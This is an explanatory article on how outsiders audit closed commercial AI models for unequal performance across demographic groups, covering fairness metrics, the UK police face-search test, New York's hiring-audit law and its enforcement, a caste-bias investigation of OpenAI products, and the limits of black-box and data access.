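# Auditing commercial AI models for unequal performance across demographic groups without the developer's help

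## What an outside audit of a commercial model measures

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of whether an automated system behaves as expected. Journalists, academics and regulators use such audits to check whether a commercial artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as a face matcher or a credit scorer, works as well for one demographic group as for another. Researchers use the term "disparate performance" for a difference between groups in how often the model is right or in the kinds of error it makes. Developers usually keep the model and the data behind it secret, so an outside auditor has to rely on what the product does when somebody uses it.

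### A product that is accurate on average

In 2025, police forces across the UK used software from the German company Cognitec to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the photographs that most resemble it. Police ran about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of a test that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned.

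For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers photographed 401 volunteers and placed one photograph of each among about 180,000 custody images. In 3,513 searches for someone who was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first 3,510 times, or 99.9%.

That figure covers only searches for people who were in the database. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in it, so any match was a mistake. The software gives each photograph a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches produced a false match. The rate was 0.04% for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. The exact ratio between the groups is uncertain because the White figure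 rests on so few false matches that its standard error is as large as the figure, but chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tests.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match, but the software then found the right person in only 91.9% of searches (97.9% for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects). Asian subjects had the best hit rate at this setting but a far worse false-match rate than White subjects at another, so whether the product works worse for them depends on which error is being measured. A missed match can lose the police a lead, while a false match can put an innocent person from the database on a list of possible suspects, although trained staff are supposed to check each list before anyone acts on it. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*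 that forces lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

A result like this applies only to the version of the product that was tested. Cognitec replied that upgrades since that version had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. But in November 2026 police inspectors still described an algorithm that was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

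Speech recognition has similar gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compares four companies' products on recordings from the US Pacific Northwest by word error rate, roughly the number of transcription mistakes per hundred words spoken. The average rate across the four products was 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. The gaps varied by product. Google's error rate was 16% for Caucasian American speakers and 26% for African American speakers, while IBM's was 21% for both groups and 35% for Chicano speakers.

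### Where the gaps can come from, and why outsiders cannot look

Developers choose a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, rather than writing rules for telling faces or vowels apart. They then run a training procedure that changes the parameters little by little to reduce the average error over a set of examples. The average weights each group by its share of the examples. If 95% of the examples come from group A and 5% from group B, cutting the error rate on group A from 5% to 4% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points, while cutting the error rate on group B from 20% to 10% lowers it by only 0.5. Training therefore favours the one-point improvement for group A. Group B also supplies fewer examples of its distinctive features, such as the sounds of a dialect.

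*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), a paper on the users of speech recognition, attributes the racial gaps primarily to developers training their systems mostly on Standard American English from disproportionately white speakers. This explanation is plausible but hard for an outsider to confirm for a particular product. Customers typically buy access through an application programming interface (API), which sends inputs to the company's computers and returns outputs, while the parameters and training data stay with the company.

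Developers have lately become less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scored developers of large general-purpose models out of 100 and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. California and the European Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*), but a summary can leave out how many people of each group the data contain. Even regulators can learn of problems late. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias in the police software only about a week before the government published the test, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police (ICO, 2025, *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial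 recognition technology report*).

### Error rates and gaps, worked through

An invented example is enough to define the usual measures. A lender buys a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and approves those predicted to repay. An auditor runs the model on 1,000 past applicants whose repayment records are known.

| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
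| Repaid, model approves | 576 | 80 |
| Repaid, model refuses (false negative) | 24 | 20 |
| Did not repay, model approves (false positive) | 24 | 12 |
| Did not repay, model refuses | 176 | 88 |

The model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 cases, so the seller can truthfully advertise 92% accuracy. The error rate is (24 + 24) / 800, or 6%, for group A and (20 + 12) / 200, or 16%, for group B. The error gap is the difference between the two rates, 10 percentage points.

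The false negative rate is the share of actual positives, here people who repaid, whom the model wrongly refuses. It is 24 / 600 = 4% for group A and 20 / 100 = 20% for group B. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives, here people who did not repay, whom the model wrongly approves. It is 24 / 200 = 12% for group A and 12 / 100 = 12% for group B. Creditworthy people in group B are therefore five times as likely to be refused as those in group A, while people who would not repay are equally likely to be approved in both groups. False negatives are the errors that harm applicants in lending, because a positive result gets them the loan. In a police face search, a positive result is bad for the person identified, so the harmful errors are false positives.

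The demographic parity gap is the difference between how often each group gets the favourable answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In this table the rates are (576 + 24) / 800 = 75% for group A and (80 + 12) / 200 = 46% for group B, a gap of 29 points. Since 75% of group A and 50% of group B repaid, a model that made no mistakes would still have a gap of 25 points. Error counts cannot settle whether such a gap is unfair, because that is a dispute about lending and the history behind the repayment rates.

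Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, give the standard formulas. With Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the truth and A for the group, the demographic parity gap is

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|.

"Equality of opportunity" is the same difference among people for whom Y = 1, which in the table is 96% − 80% = 16 points. "Equalized odds" is the larger of that difference and the corresponding one among people for whom Y = 0. The second difference is zero here, so equalized odds is also 16 points. Like the error gap, both measures require the auditor to know the true answer for each test case, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a strong assumption. An auditor can compute demographic parity without the true answers, which helps explain why it is popular with outside auditors.

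All of these numbers also depend on whom the auditor tests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues took a model trained on Californians to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its true demographic parity gap between the sexes was one percentage point. When they measured the same model with people from other US states, the estimate was off by about 13 points on average, and data from six states, including Utah and Wyoming, would have led an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the model. They also proved that in the worst case the error grows in direct proportion to the statistical distance between the auditor's population and the population the model is actually used on. An outsider who does not know who the company's customers are can therefore report a wrong gap even if every calculation is correct.

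### Three questions that need separate answers

Auditors of closed models ask whether the model performs worse for a group, whether it treats comparable people differently, and whether its training data contained too few examples of the group. Each question requires different evidence, although news coverage tends to group all three under the word "bias".

Auditors measure performance by comparing error rates across groups. To check for equal treatment, they usually run a matched-pair test, in which they send the model two inputs identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compare the outputs. They can do this without knowing the correct answer.

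An error gap between groups and a response to applicants' names can each occur without the other. A lender's model might never receive a name or any other sign of group, and rely on the length of an applicant's credit history. If that length predicts repayment well in group A and badly in group B, the model can have a large error gap, but changing the name on an application will change nothing. Another model might wrongly approve 10% of group A, wrongly refuse 10% of group B and make no other mistakes. Its error gap is zero, but it may still answer two applications differently because of the names on them.

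A group is under-represented in the training data if its share of the data is smaller than its share of a reference population, which is the mix of groups that the auditor says the data should have had. The auditor needs to justify the choice of reference population because it can change the result. For example, Black people make up 4.0% of the population of England and Wales in the census figures that the National Physical Laboratory cites. If 10% of the faces in a set of training photographs were Black, Black people would be over-represented relative to the census but under-represented relative to an even split between Black, Asian and White people.

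An error gap also does not prove that the group was scarce in the training data. Juarez, Yeom and Fredrikson (2022) point out in *Black-Box Audits for Group Distribution Shifts* that the choice of learning algorithm or input features can also make a model less accurate for one group, and that a skewed sample does not necessarily produce an unfair model. A group that makes up 2% of ten million examples still has 200,000, which may be enough for an easy task. In the police test, a shortage of Black women's photographs in Cognitec's training data might explain the 9.9% false-match rate, but the laboratory did not examine those data. A shortage of Asian faces alone would not readily explain why Asian subjects had both the best hit rate and many more false matches than White subjects.

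Knowing the cause of an accuracy gap helps identify the remedy. Juarez and colleagues argue that the gap alone doesn't show what the developer should change, whereas critics who have evidence of an unrepresentative training set can specifically demand that the developer collect more balanced data. Their method infers the make-up of the training data by comparing the audited model with models that the auditor has trained on data of known composition.

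### Kinds of auditor and levels of access

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer audits its own product. In a second-party audit, the developer pays someone else to do it. In a third-party audit, the auditor, such as a newspaper or a university group, has no contract with the developer and no stake in the result. Many third-party audits are also non-collaborative, meaning that the auditor works without the developer's help and possibly against its wishes.

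Other writers use these terms differently, so a claim that a product has passed a "third-party audit" means little without the definition behind it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) counts a test by a buyer, or by someone the buyer hires, as second-party, and notes that investigations by journalists and academics are by convention not considered audits at all. Under that definition, the police test was a second-party audit, because the Home Office was Cognitec's customer. If the classification depends on who pays, the laboratory was an outside auditor, though its client had an obvious interest in the software it had bought.

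How much an auditor can see is separate from whom the auditor works for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Partial or "grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. Full or "white-box" access lets the auditor inspect the parameters and internal calculations and retrain the model. White-box access does not include the training data, which Casper and colleagues class as "outside-the-box" access, along with source code, documentation and the company's internal test results.

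Casper and colleagues consider black-box testing too weak for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to cover, so the findings depend on which ones the auditor tries, and the auditor cannot separate the model from any filters the company has placed around it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and sees more merit in it. It yields direct evidence about the actual system, whatever is inside, and an auditor can ask a model the same question repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a human hiring manager. The paper goes too far in adding that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, since a company that recognises the auditor's queries could answer them differently. For measuring an error gap, though, the filters are less of a drawback than Casper and colleagues suggest, because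 errors in the filtered output are the ones that affect customers and the people they use the product on. Black-box access is a much more serious limitation for the question about training data, which an auditor with the data could answer by counting.

An outside audit generally starts with a suitable auditor getting access to the product. The auditor then builds a set of test cases and measures the performance gap between demographic groups, taking care that the company cannot spot the test and adjust its answers. If there is a gap, the auditor may try to infer whether the worse-served group was scarce in the training data. The auditor then publishes the results and tries to get a company, a regulator or a legislature to act.

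## Who can audit, and what each kind of auditor can and cannot do

The 2022 survey *Who Audits the Auditors?* sorted auditors by their contractual relationship with the developer. Their profession also affects what they can see and whether a company has to answer them. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, civil society groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies, including 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, and concluded that only some audits lead to consequences for the company or its product. The table gives the typical position of each kind of auditor.

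| Auditor | Independence | Usual access | Skill and money | Legal exposure and power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Model, training data and usage records | Plenty of both | Bad results can attract lawsuits; decides what to publish |
| Paid auditor | The client chooses and pays | Whatever the client hands over | Specialist staff, funded by fees | A contract offers some protection but can restrict publication |
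| Journalist | Independent of the developer, but needs a story | A customer's access, public records, leaks | Often borrows technical skill; small budgets | Risks legal threats; can ask for a reply but not compel one |
| Academic | Usually high, unless the industry pays for the work | A customer's access, sometimes shared data | Strong on method, often slow; grants | Risks legal threats; cannot compel a reply |
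| Civil society group | Independent of the developer, but has a cause | A customer's access, reports from affected people | Varies widely; donations | Risks legal threats; can campaign or support a lawsuit |
| Government test laboratory | Independent of the developer, but may work for its customer | Software from the developer or buyer, sometimes official data | Strong on measurement; public money | Low exposure; usually no power to compel |
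| Regulator | High, within political limits | Can demand documents where the law allows | Often short of specialists | Can investigate and penalise |

Auditors with the best access tend to be the least independent. The National Physical Laboratory could search real custody photographs because it was working for the Home Office, which had bought the software. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition programs for the whole industry, but it relies on developers to submit them.

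Outsiders without such an arrangement need another source of evidence. ProPublica used public records for its 2016 audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Other auditors test a substitute for the product. Birhane and colleagues mention an audit of the exam-monitoring product Proctorio in which the auditors tested OpenCV, the free software it uses. A test like this can expose a weakness in the shared component, but it misses anything the company has added or corrected.

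External auditors also lack legal protection, and Birhane and colleagues warn that companies may retaliate against them or attack their methods once the results are out.

### The case for auditing without permission

A developer that grants an auditor access can attach conditions. It can steer the auditor away from a product that might test badly or insist on approving the report. An outsider who buys the product as an ordinary customer chooses what to test and which groups to compare, and can publish unfavorable results without the developer's approval. This can also be cheap, since a small test of a chatbot needs little more than an account and a set of questions.

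This freedom would matter less if developers reported their own tests fully. To check whether they do, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing general-purpose models and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely from third parties. They scored each document on seven subjects, including bias, performance gaps between groups, privacy and environmental costs. A document scored 0 if it contained no evaluation of a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

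Developers' reports scored 0.72 on average, and third-party evaluations scored 2.62. The difference was largest for performance gaps between groups, where a developer's odds of reaching a higher score were about 1/260 of a third party's in the researchers' statistical model.

Some of this difference comes from how the researchers built the sample. A developer's release report scores zero on every subject it leaves out, but outside studies were included because they had evaluated something. The academic papers also generally had to be peer-reviewed. The scores measure how fully a test was reported, not whether the test was sound. The comparison is still good evidence that a reader looking for performance gaps will find more in outsiders' work than in the documents released with a model.

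Developers have also been reporting less about bias. Meta's OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models scored 3 for bias reporting, but none of the four later Llama releases in the sample scored above 1. Across all developers, the average fell from about 0.9 for models released in the first half of 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. It rose to 1.09 in the next quarter, so the decline may not last, though that quarter covers only 11 models. Scores for reporting on performance gaps did not fall in the same way, but their average never rose above 1 between mid-2023 and the end of the study.

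Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for developers. One said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay". The same person added that companies often run such evaluations only if doing so helps sell the product, affects business results or satisfies a regulator. The interviews were few and anonymous, so they illustrate a motive but don't show how common it is.

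Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can authoritatively report where their training data came from, what training cost, and who labelled and moderated content. Outside auditors concentrate on famous models, especially American ones, so a less popular product may get no scrutiny.

Auditors are also limited because many consequential products are not sold to the public. A job applicant sees only their own result from a hiring tool. A researcher might submit invented applications, but would not see the real applicants' scores. Legislators can get around this by requiring the tool's customers to pay for an audit, as New York City has done.

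### What paid audits produce: New York's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote in New York City. An employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The company that sells the tool has no such duty, though it may arrange an audit that its customers can use. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, explains these rules in its official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

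The agency does not approve or license auditors. It disqualifies anyone who works for the employer or the seller, helped develop or use the tool, or has a direct financial interest in either company. A consultancy that the employer hires for the audit can still qualify, so the law's "independent" auditor is often a second-party auditor under Raji and colleagues' definition.

Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the number of people the auditor could not assign to a group, and the results. The law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

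The main result is the impact ratio. To calculate it for each group, the auditor divides the share of the group that the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Under their long-standing "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces many federal workplace civil rights laws, calls this "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. New York requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

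Like the demographic parity gap, the impact ratio compares only selection rates, dividing them instead of subtracting, so it doesn't measure whether the tool's choices were correct. An employer could publish perfect ratios for a tool that picks the best men but picks women at random.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find up to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no public collection and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences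 hiring enough to be covered.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. An audit reports many ratios, and chance can produce a low one in a small group, so 53% is not the share of tools that discriminate. But it shows that audits the employer has paid for can turn up unfavourable numbers, at least when a law dictates the calculation and requires publication.

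Missing data make the numbers much less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in a few audits this information was incomplete for more than half of them. The city forbids auditors from filling the gaps by guessing, for example from applicants' names.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing applicants could change the results. Suppose that n known members of a group applied and s of them advanced, while x applicants have no recorded group. If all x belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between

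s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose the example above also had 50 applicants whose sex was unknown. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 / 150, or 27%, with none of them advancing, to 90 / 150, or 60%, with all of them advancing. With the men's rate held at 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

By this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even then, a reader cannot tell whether those 28% would pass the four-fifths rule.

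The data also varied in quality. About three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, for which the city has set no standards. Some of these auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the scores don't measure how the tool treats anyone.

Even real records can mislead, because the law lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs. Suppose a tool advances 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for one job, and 50 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women for another. In each job, the impact ratio for the group that advances less often is 0.625 (50% divided by 80%). In the pooled data, 130 of 200 men and 130 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1 and the disparities don't show.

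The auditors' verdicts also deserve caution. One firm declared whether tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm failed a tool. They do not show that it bent its findings to please clients, and employers might be withholding bad reports. In either case, the public sees mostly passes.

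### Enforcement of the law

Somebody also has to check that employers comply. In June 2025 the head of the city's enforcement agency told a council committee that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this when the law passed. She added that few people had complained (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work up to that June, which suggests one reason for the silence. The comptroller's staff called the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly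 breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The agency looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, including doubts about auditors' independence. The agency had the legal power, but it depended on academics and campaigners to find out which companies to check. It got the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose staff also worked on Gerchick and colleagues' study.

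The city accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a way to find offenders without them, and it would not commit to investigating all of the possible violations. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under this law and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample, so it stands to gain if employers expect tougher enforcement.

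WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, reports that by November 2026 the agency had a larger budget and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. He can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over evidence. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But pricing and subscriptions are also among the agency's priorities, so it may not use its added capacity on hiring audits.

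Other states might not copy this approach. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law that, from October 2027, will require employers to tell applicants about AI hiring tools but not to have the tools audited. Connecticut courts will be able to consider an employer's anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, which gives companies a reason to pay for tests but does not require them to publish the results.

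### A newsroom audits ChatGPT for caste bias

New York's law covers only race and sex, and so do nearly all audits under it. An outsider can examine groups that neither the law nor the developer has chosen. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review published an investigation of caste bias in two OpenAI products, GPT-5 (the model that then ran ChatGPT) and Sora (which generates videos from written descriptions). Caste is a hereditary system of social rank in India, a country that OpenAI's chief executive had described as the company's second-largest market.

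The magazine worked with Jay Chooi, a Harvard undergraduate who researches AI safety. They modelled their test on fairness studies from the University of Oxford and New York University, and ran it with Inspect, a testing framework developed in the UK for AI safety work. A small newsroom team could therefore use an established method and existing software.

The investigation found caste bias in both products. According to Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), GPT-5 often completed the sentence "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", the name for historically oppressed castes. When researchers asked who was clever, it overwhelmingly chose "Brahmin", traditionally the highest caste. For Sora, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why AI caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, reports that 3 of the first 10 images generated from the magazine's prompt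 "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals. Ten images are too few to estimate a rate, but the failure is serious even if uncommon.

Sentence completions reveal a model's stereotypes but don't show whether it makes more errors for some groups than for others. A model that links Dalits with sewage work might still answer Dalit users' questions as accurately as anyone else's. The investigation does give OpenAI a specific fault to look for, but OpenAI had no legal duty to reply to the magazine or correct the fault. New York's agency, by contrast, can subpoena a company that ignores it.

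### Objections to outside auditors

A developer can object that outsiders do not know how people use its product. The auditor's test cases may be rare in practice or come from a different population. In Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' experiments, using data from other US states was enough to distort the results. An auditor can reduce the problem by publishing the test cases and limiting the claim to them. If a speech recogniser does badly on published recordings, the developer can argue that its customers speak differently, but it then has a reason to release its own figures.

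Outsiders can sometimes study real use directly. Stanford researchers studied 4 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,700 jobs at 150 employers that all used the same seller's hiring tool. They applied the four-fifths rule to each job separately, which avoids the pooling problem in New York, and found substantial racial disparities, according to the summary that Stephens (2026) reposted as *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*. Marketplace's *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds* reports that the seller was Pymetrics, whose tool assesses applicants through video games. One of the researchers said that the company actively tries to remove bias. An audit on this scale depends on somebody sharing the records, so it answers the objection only for the few products whose records are shared.

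Critics can also question outsiders' expertise. Few reporters have training in statistics, and a badly worded prompt or an unrepresentative sample can make a gap appear where none exists. MIT Technology Review addressed this by bringing in a researcher and borrowing a tested method. Professional status doesn't guarantee competence either, since some of the paid auditors in New York used random numbers. Readers can judge an audit better by whether the auditor has published enough for someone else to repeat the test than by the auditor's credentials. Reuel and colleagues' top score requires something close to this.

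The objection about incentives is harder to answer. Newspapers gain readers and campaign groups gain support from a scandal, while a finding that a product treats everyone equally may never be published. An auditor who tries twenty comparisons and reports only the worst can make almost any model look biased. Paid auditors have the opposite incentive. Gerchick and colleagues cite a concern about "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that makes a tool look fairer than it is.

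Publishing the method lets readers find mistakes in the tests an auditor reports, but not see whether the auditor left out others. An outside auditor can guard against suspicion of selective reporting by publicly registering the groups, test cases and main measure before running anything, and then reporting every result. The developer might see the plan and prepare for the test, so the auditor can instead leave the plan with a third party and release it with the findings.

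## Getting access to a closed model, and the legal limits

An outside auditor usually starts with an ordinary customer's access, which shows the product's answers and little else. Volunteers, public records and researcher programmes can supply more information, but each leaves gaps that affect what the auditor can measure. The law also limits what an auditor can safely do with the product and with data about the people in the test.

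### Lawful routes to a closed model

A paid API is best for large tests because the auditor can write a short program that sends thousands of inputs and stores the answers. The auditor can often also choose which version of the model to query. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) examined the access that six developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave outside researchers. It found that thorough testing could be expensive and that most of the developers did not say clearly when they changed a model or the filters around it. An auditor who repeats a test a month later may therefore be unknowingly testing a different product.

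A company can also use different instructions and filters in its app than in its API. Testing the app shows what the public gets, but it takes longer, and the answers may depend on the account's history or the user's location. Some auditors deal with this by creating "sock puppets", fictitious accounts that differ in one characteristic, such as the user's stated sex.

An auditor who cannot buy the product may be able to test an open component inside it, as the auditors of Proctorio did with OpenCV. They didn't need the company's permission, and anyone with a copy of an open component can inspect its code and run as many tests as they like. But the company may use different settings from the auditor's. For instance, a face detector has a threshold for how closely part of an image must resemble a face to count as one, and a company can lower it so that the software misses fewer faces.

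Users can donate records of their own experience, for example through a browser extension that copies what a website shows them. This gives the auditor real, personalised results that a test account might not reproduce. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the auditor does not control what they do. Companies can also object, and *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that corporate pressure ended an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

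If a government uses the product, a public-records request or a lawsuit may produce data on real decisions. ProPublica got its COMPAS data through a records request, and Koulish and Evans used court orders to get data on a risk-scoring system at the US immigration enforcement agency. Such records can include both the model's answer and what later happened to each person, so the auditor can calculate error rates. The records may lack some of the model's inputs, as other researchers have suggested the COMPAS data did.

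Governments can be as secretive as companies. The Netherlands refused a technical audit of SyRI, its system for detecting welfare fraud. The UK stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a legal challenge, but never released further information about it. Private employers and banks generally fall outside public-records laws.

Some developers run programmes that give researchers free or discounted access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that the developers controlled who got in, so they could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. The leading developers did not share their training data with anyone in these programmes. In November 2026 OpenAI expanded its programme to offer up to 200,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*. It will award the next 50,000 grants to eligible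 applicants in the order they apply, which leaves less room for favouritism. But the grant is for ChatGPT Plus, an ordinary paid subscription, so it saves researchers money without giving them more access to the model than other subscribers have.

### How far poor data distorts an audit

Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits to find out how much incomplete access matters. They trained one model to predict whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and another to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They measured each model's racial disparities, first with complete data and then with the poorer data that outsiders tend to get. They used the demographic parity gap for the parole model and the average of the group differences in true and false positive rates for the insurance model. They then counted how often the estimates from poorer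 data fell within the 95% confidence interval calculated from the complete data.

In the most restricted scenario, the auditor received only the number of right and wrong answers of each kind for each group. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had only counts like these when it investigated a childcare benefits fraud-detection algorithm in 2021, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

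An organisation can protect the people behind such counts with differential privacy, which adds random noise. A number called ε sets the amount, and in this experiment the noise changed each count by 1/ε people on average. At ε = 1, an average change of one person, essentially all the estimates from the full audit samples (about 7,750 people on parole and 66,500 New Yorkers) fell within the baseline range. At ε = 0.05, an average change of 20 people, between 63% and 99% did. An auditor can therefore use counts to answer a simple question well while the company reveals very little, provided it reports them honestly. But an auditor who has only counts cannot look for causes or compare groups that the company did not tabulate.

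In the other two scenarios, the auditor had individual records with the true outcomes. In one, the auditor also had the model's answers or could query it. In the other, the auditor knew the model's type and had to rebuild the model from part of the records. The table shows the share of estimates within the baseline range, from the worst case to the best.

| Data the auditor received | With the model's answers | With a rebuilt model |
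|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| One input variable missing | 12–93% | under 1–66% |
| 1% of values in key variables missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | under 1–65% |
| Synthetic records | under 1–7% | under 1–8% |

An estimate outside the range can still show the correct group at a disadvantage, so the table overstates how often an auditor would reach the wrong conclusion. But small samples sometimes reversed the finding. When the true gap was seven percentage points against Black people on parole, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, made the model look biased against White people.

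Companies rarely publish the full list of a model's inputs, so auditors may not know that one is missing, although they can see when a sample is small. A model run without one of its inputs behaves differently from the one in use. Where the true disparity was large, missing inputs pushed the estimated disparity towards zero, making the model look fairer than it was.

Synthetic records, which a program generates to resemble real people's data without copying anyone's, were the worst substitute. Some consultancies and campaigners promote them as a way to protect privacy during audits. In the simulations, they understated every disparity, and records from one generator, PrivBayes, showed equal treatment regardless of the actual disparity. A company that offers only synthetic data could look cooperative while concealing a disparity.

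Rebuilding the model worked about as well as having the original model's outputs when the final test samples were the same size. But rebuilding uses some of the auditor's records, and for the parole model the auditor needed about 2.6 times as many records to get reliable results. The simulation also made the optimistic assumption that the auditor knew the model's type and settings. When the French group La Quadrature du Net audited a fraud-detection algorithm for family benefits, it had no real records, so it rebuilt the model and tested it on invented families.

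The exact percentages may not apply to real audits, because the researchers created the large disparities by reassigning people's race until 95% of those with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. Few real products would have a gap that extreme. The warning about synthetic data does not depend on these altered cases, because the synthetic records also did badly where the researchers had not changed anyone's race.

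### The dispute over black-box access

Many auditors get no data from the company and can only study the model's answers to their own inputs. Besides hidden filters and the need to choose among countless possible inputs, Casper and colleagues raise three other objections to relying on these answers. Rare failures, such as one that only a hidden trigger sets off, may never appear. A chatbot's explanations are unreliable because they often do not match the process that produced its answers. And the developer cannot tell from a list of failures what to repair.

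Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, are more favourable to black-box testing, which they compare to crashing a car. An inspector who can take the car apart learns more, but the crash shows how the whole vehicle behaves. They also point out that access to the training data alone would be a poor replacement, because the same data can produce models that differ greatly in accuracy and fairness.

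Cen and Alur treat a black-box audit as a statistical test. Suppose a law caps the demographic parity gap at 5 percentage points, and an auditor wants to know whether a model complies.

An auditor with a limited number of queries can only estimate the gap, so the outcome may depend on who has to prove the case. Say the model selects 120 of 200 people from one group and 104 of 200 from the other. The observed gap is 8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, and neither the auditor nor the company can show whether the true gap is above or below the legal limit. If the law presumes that the model complies, the company wins and has no reason to release more data, whereas under the opposite presumption it needs to produce better evidence.

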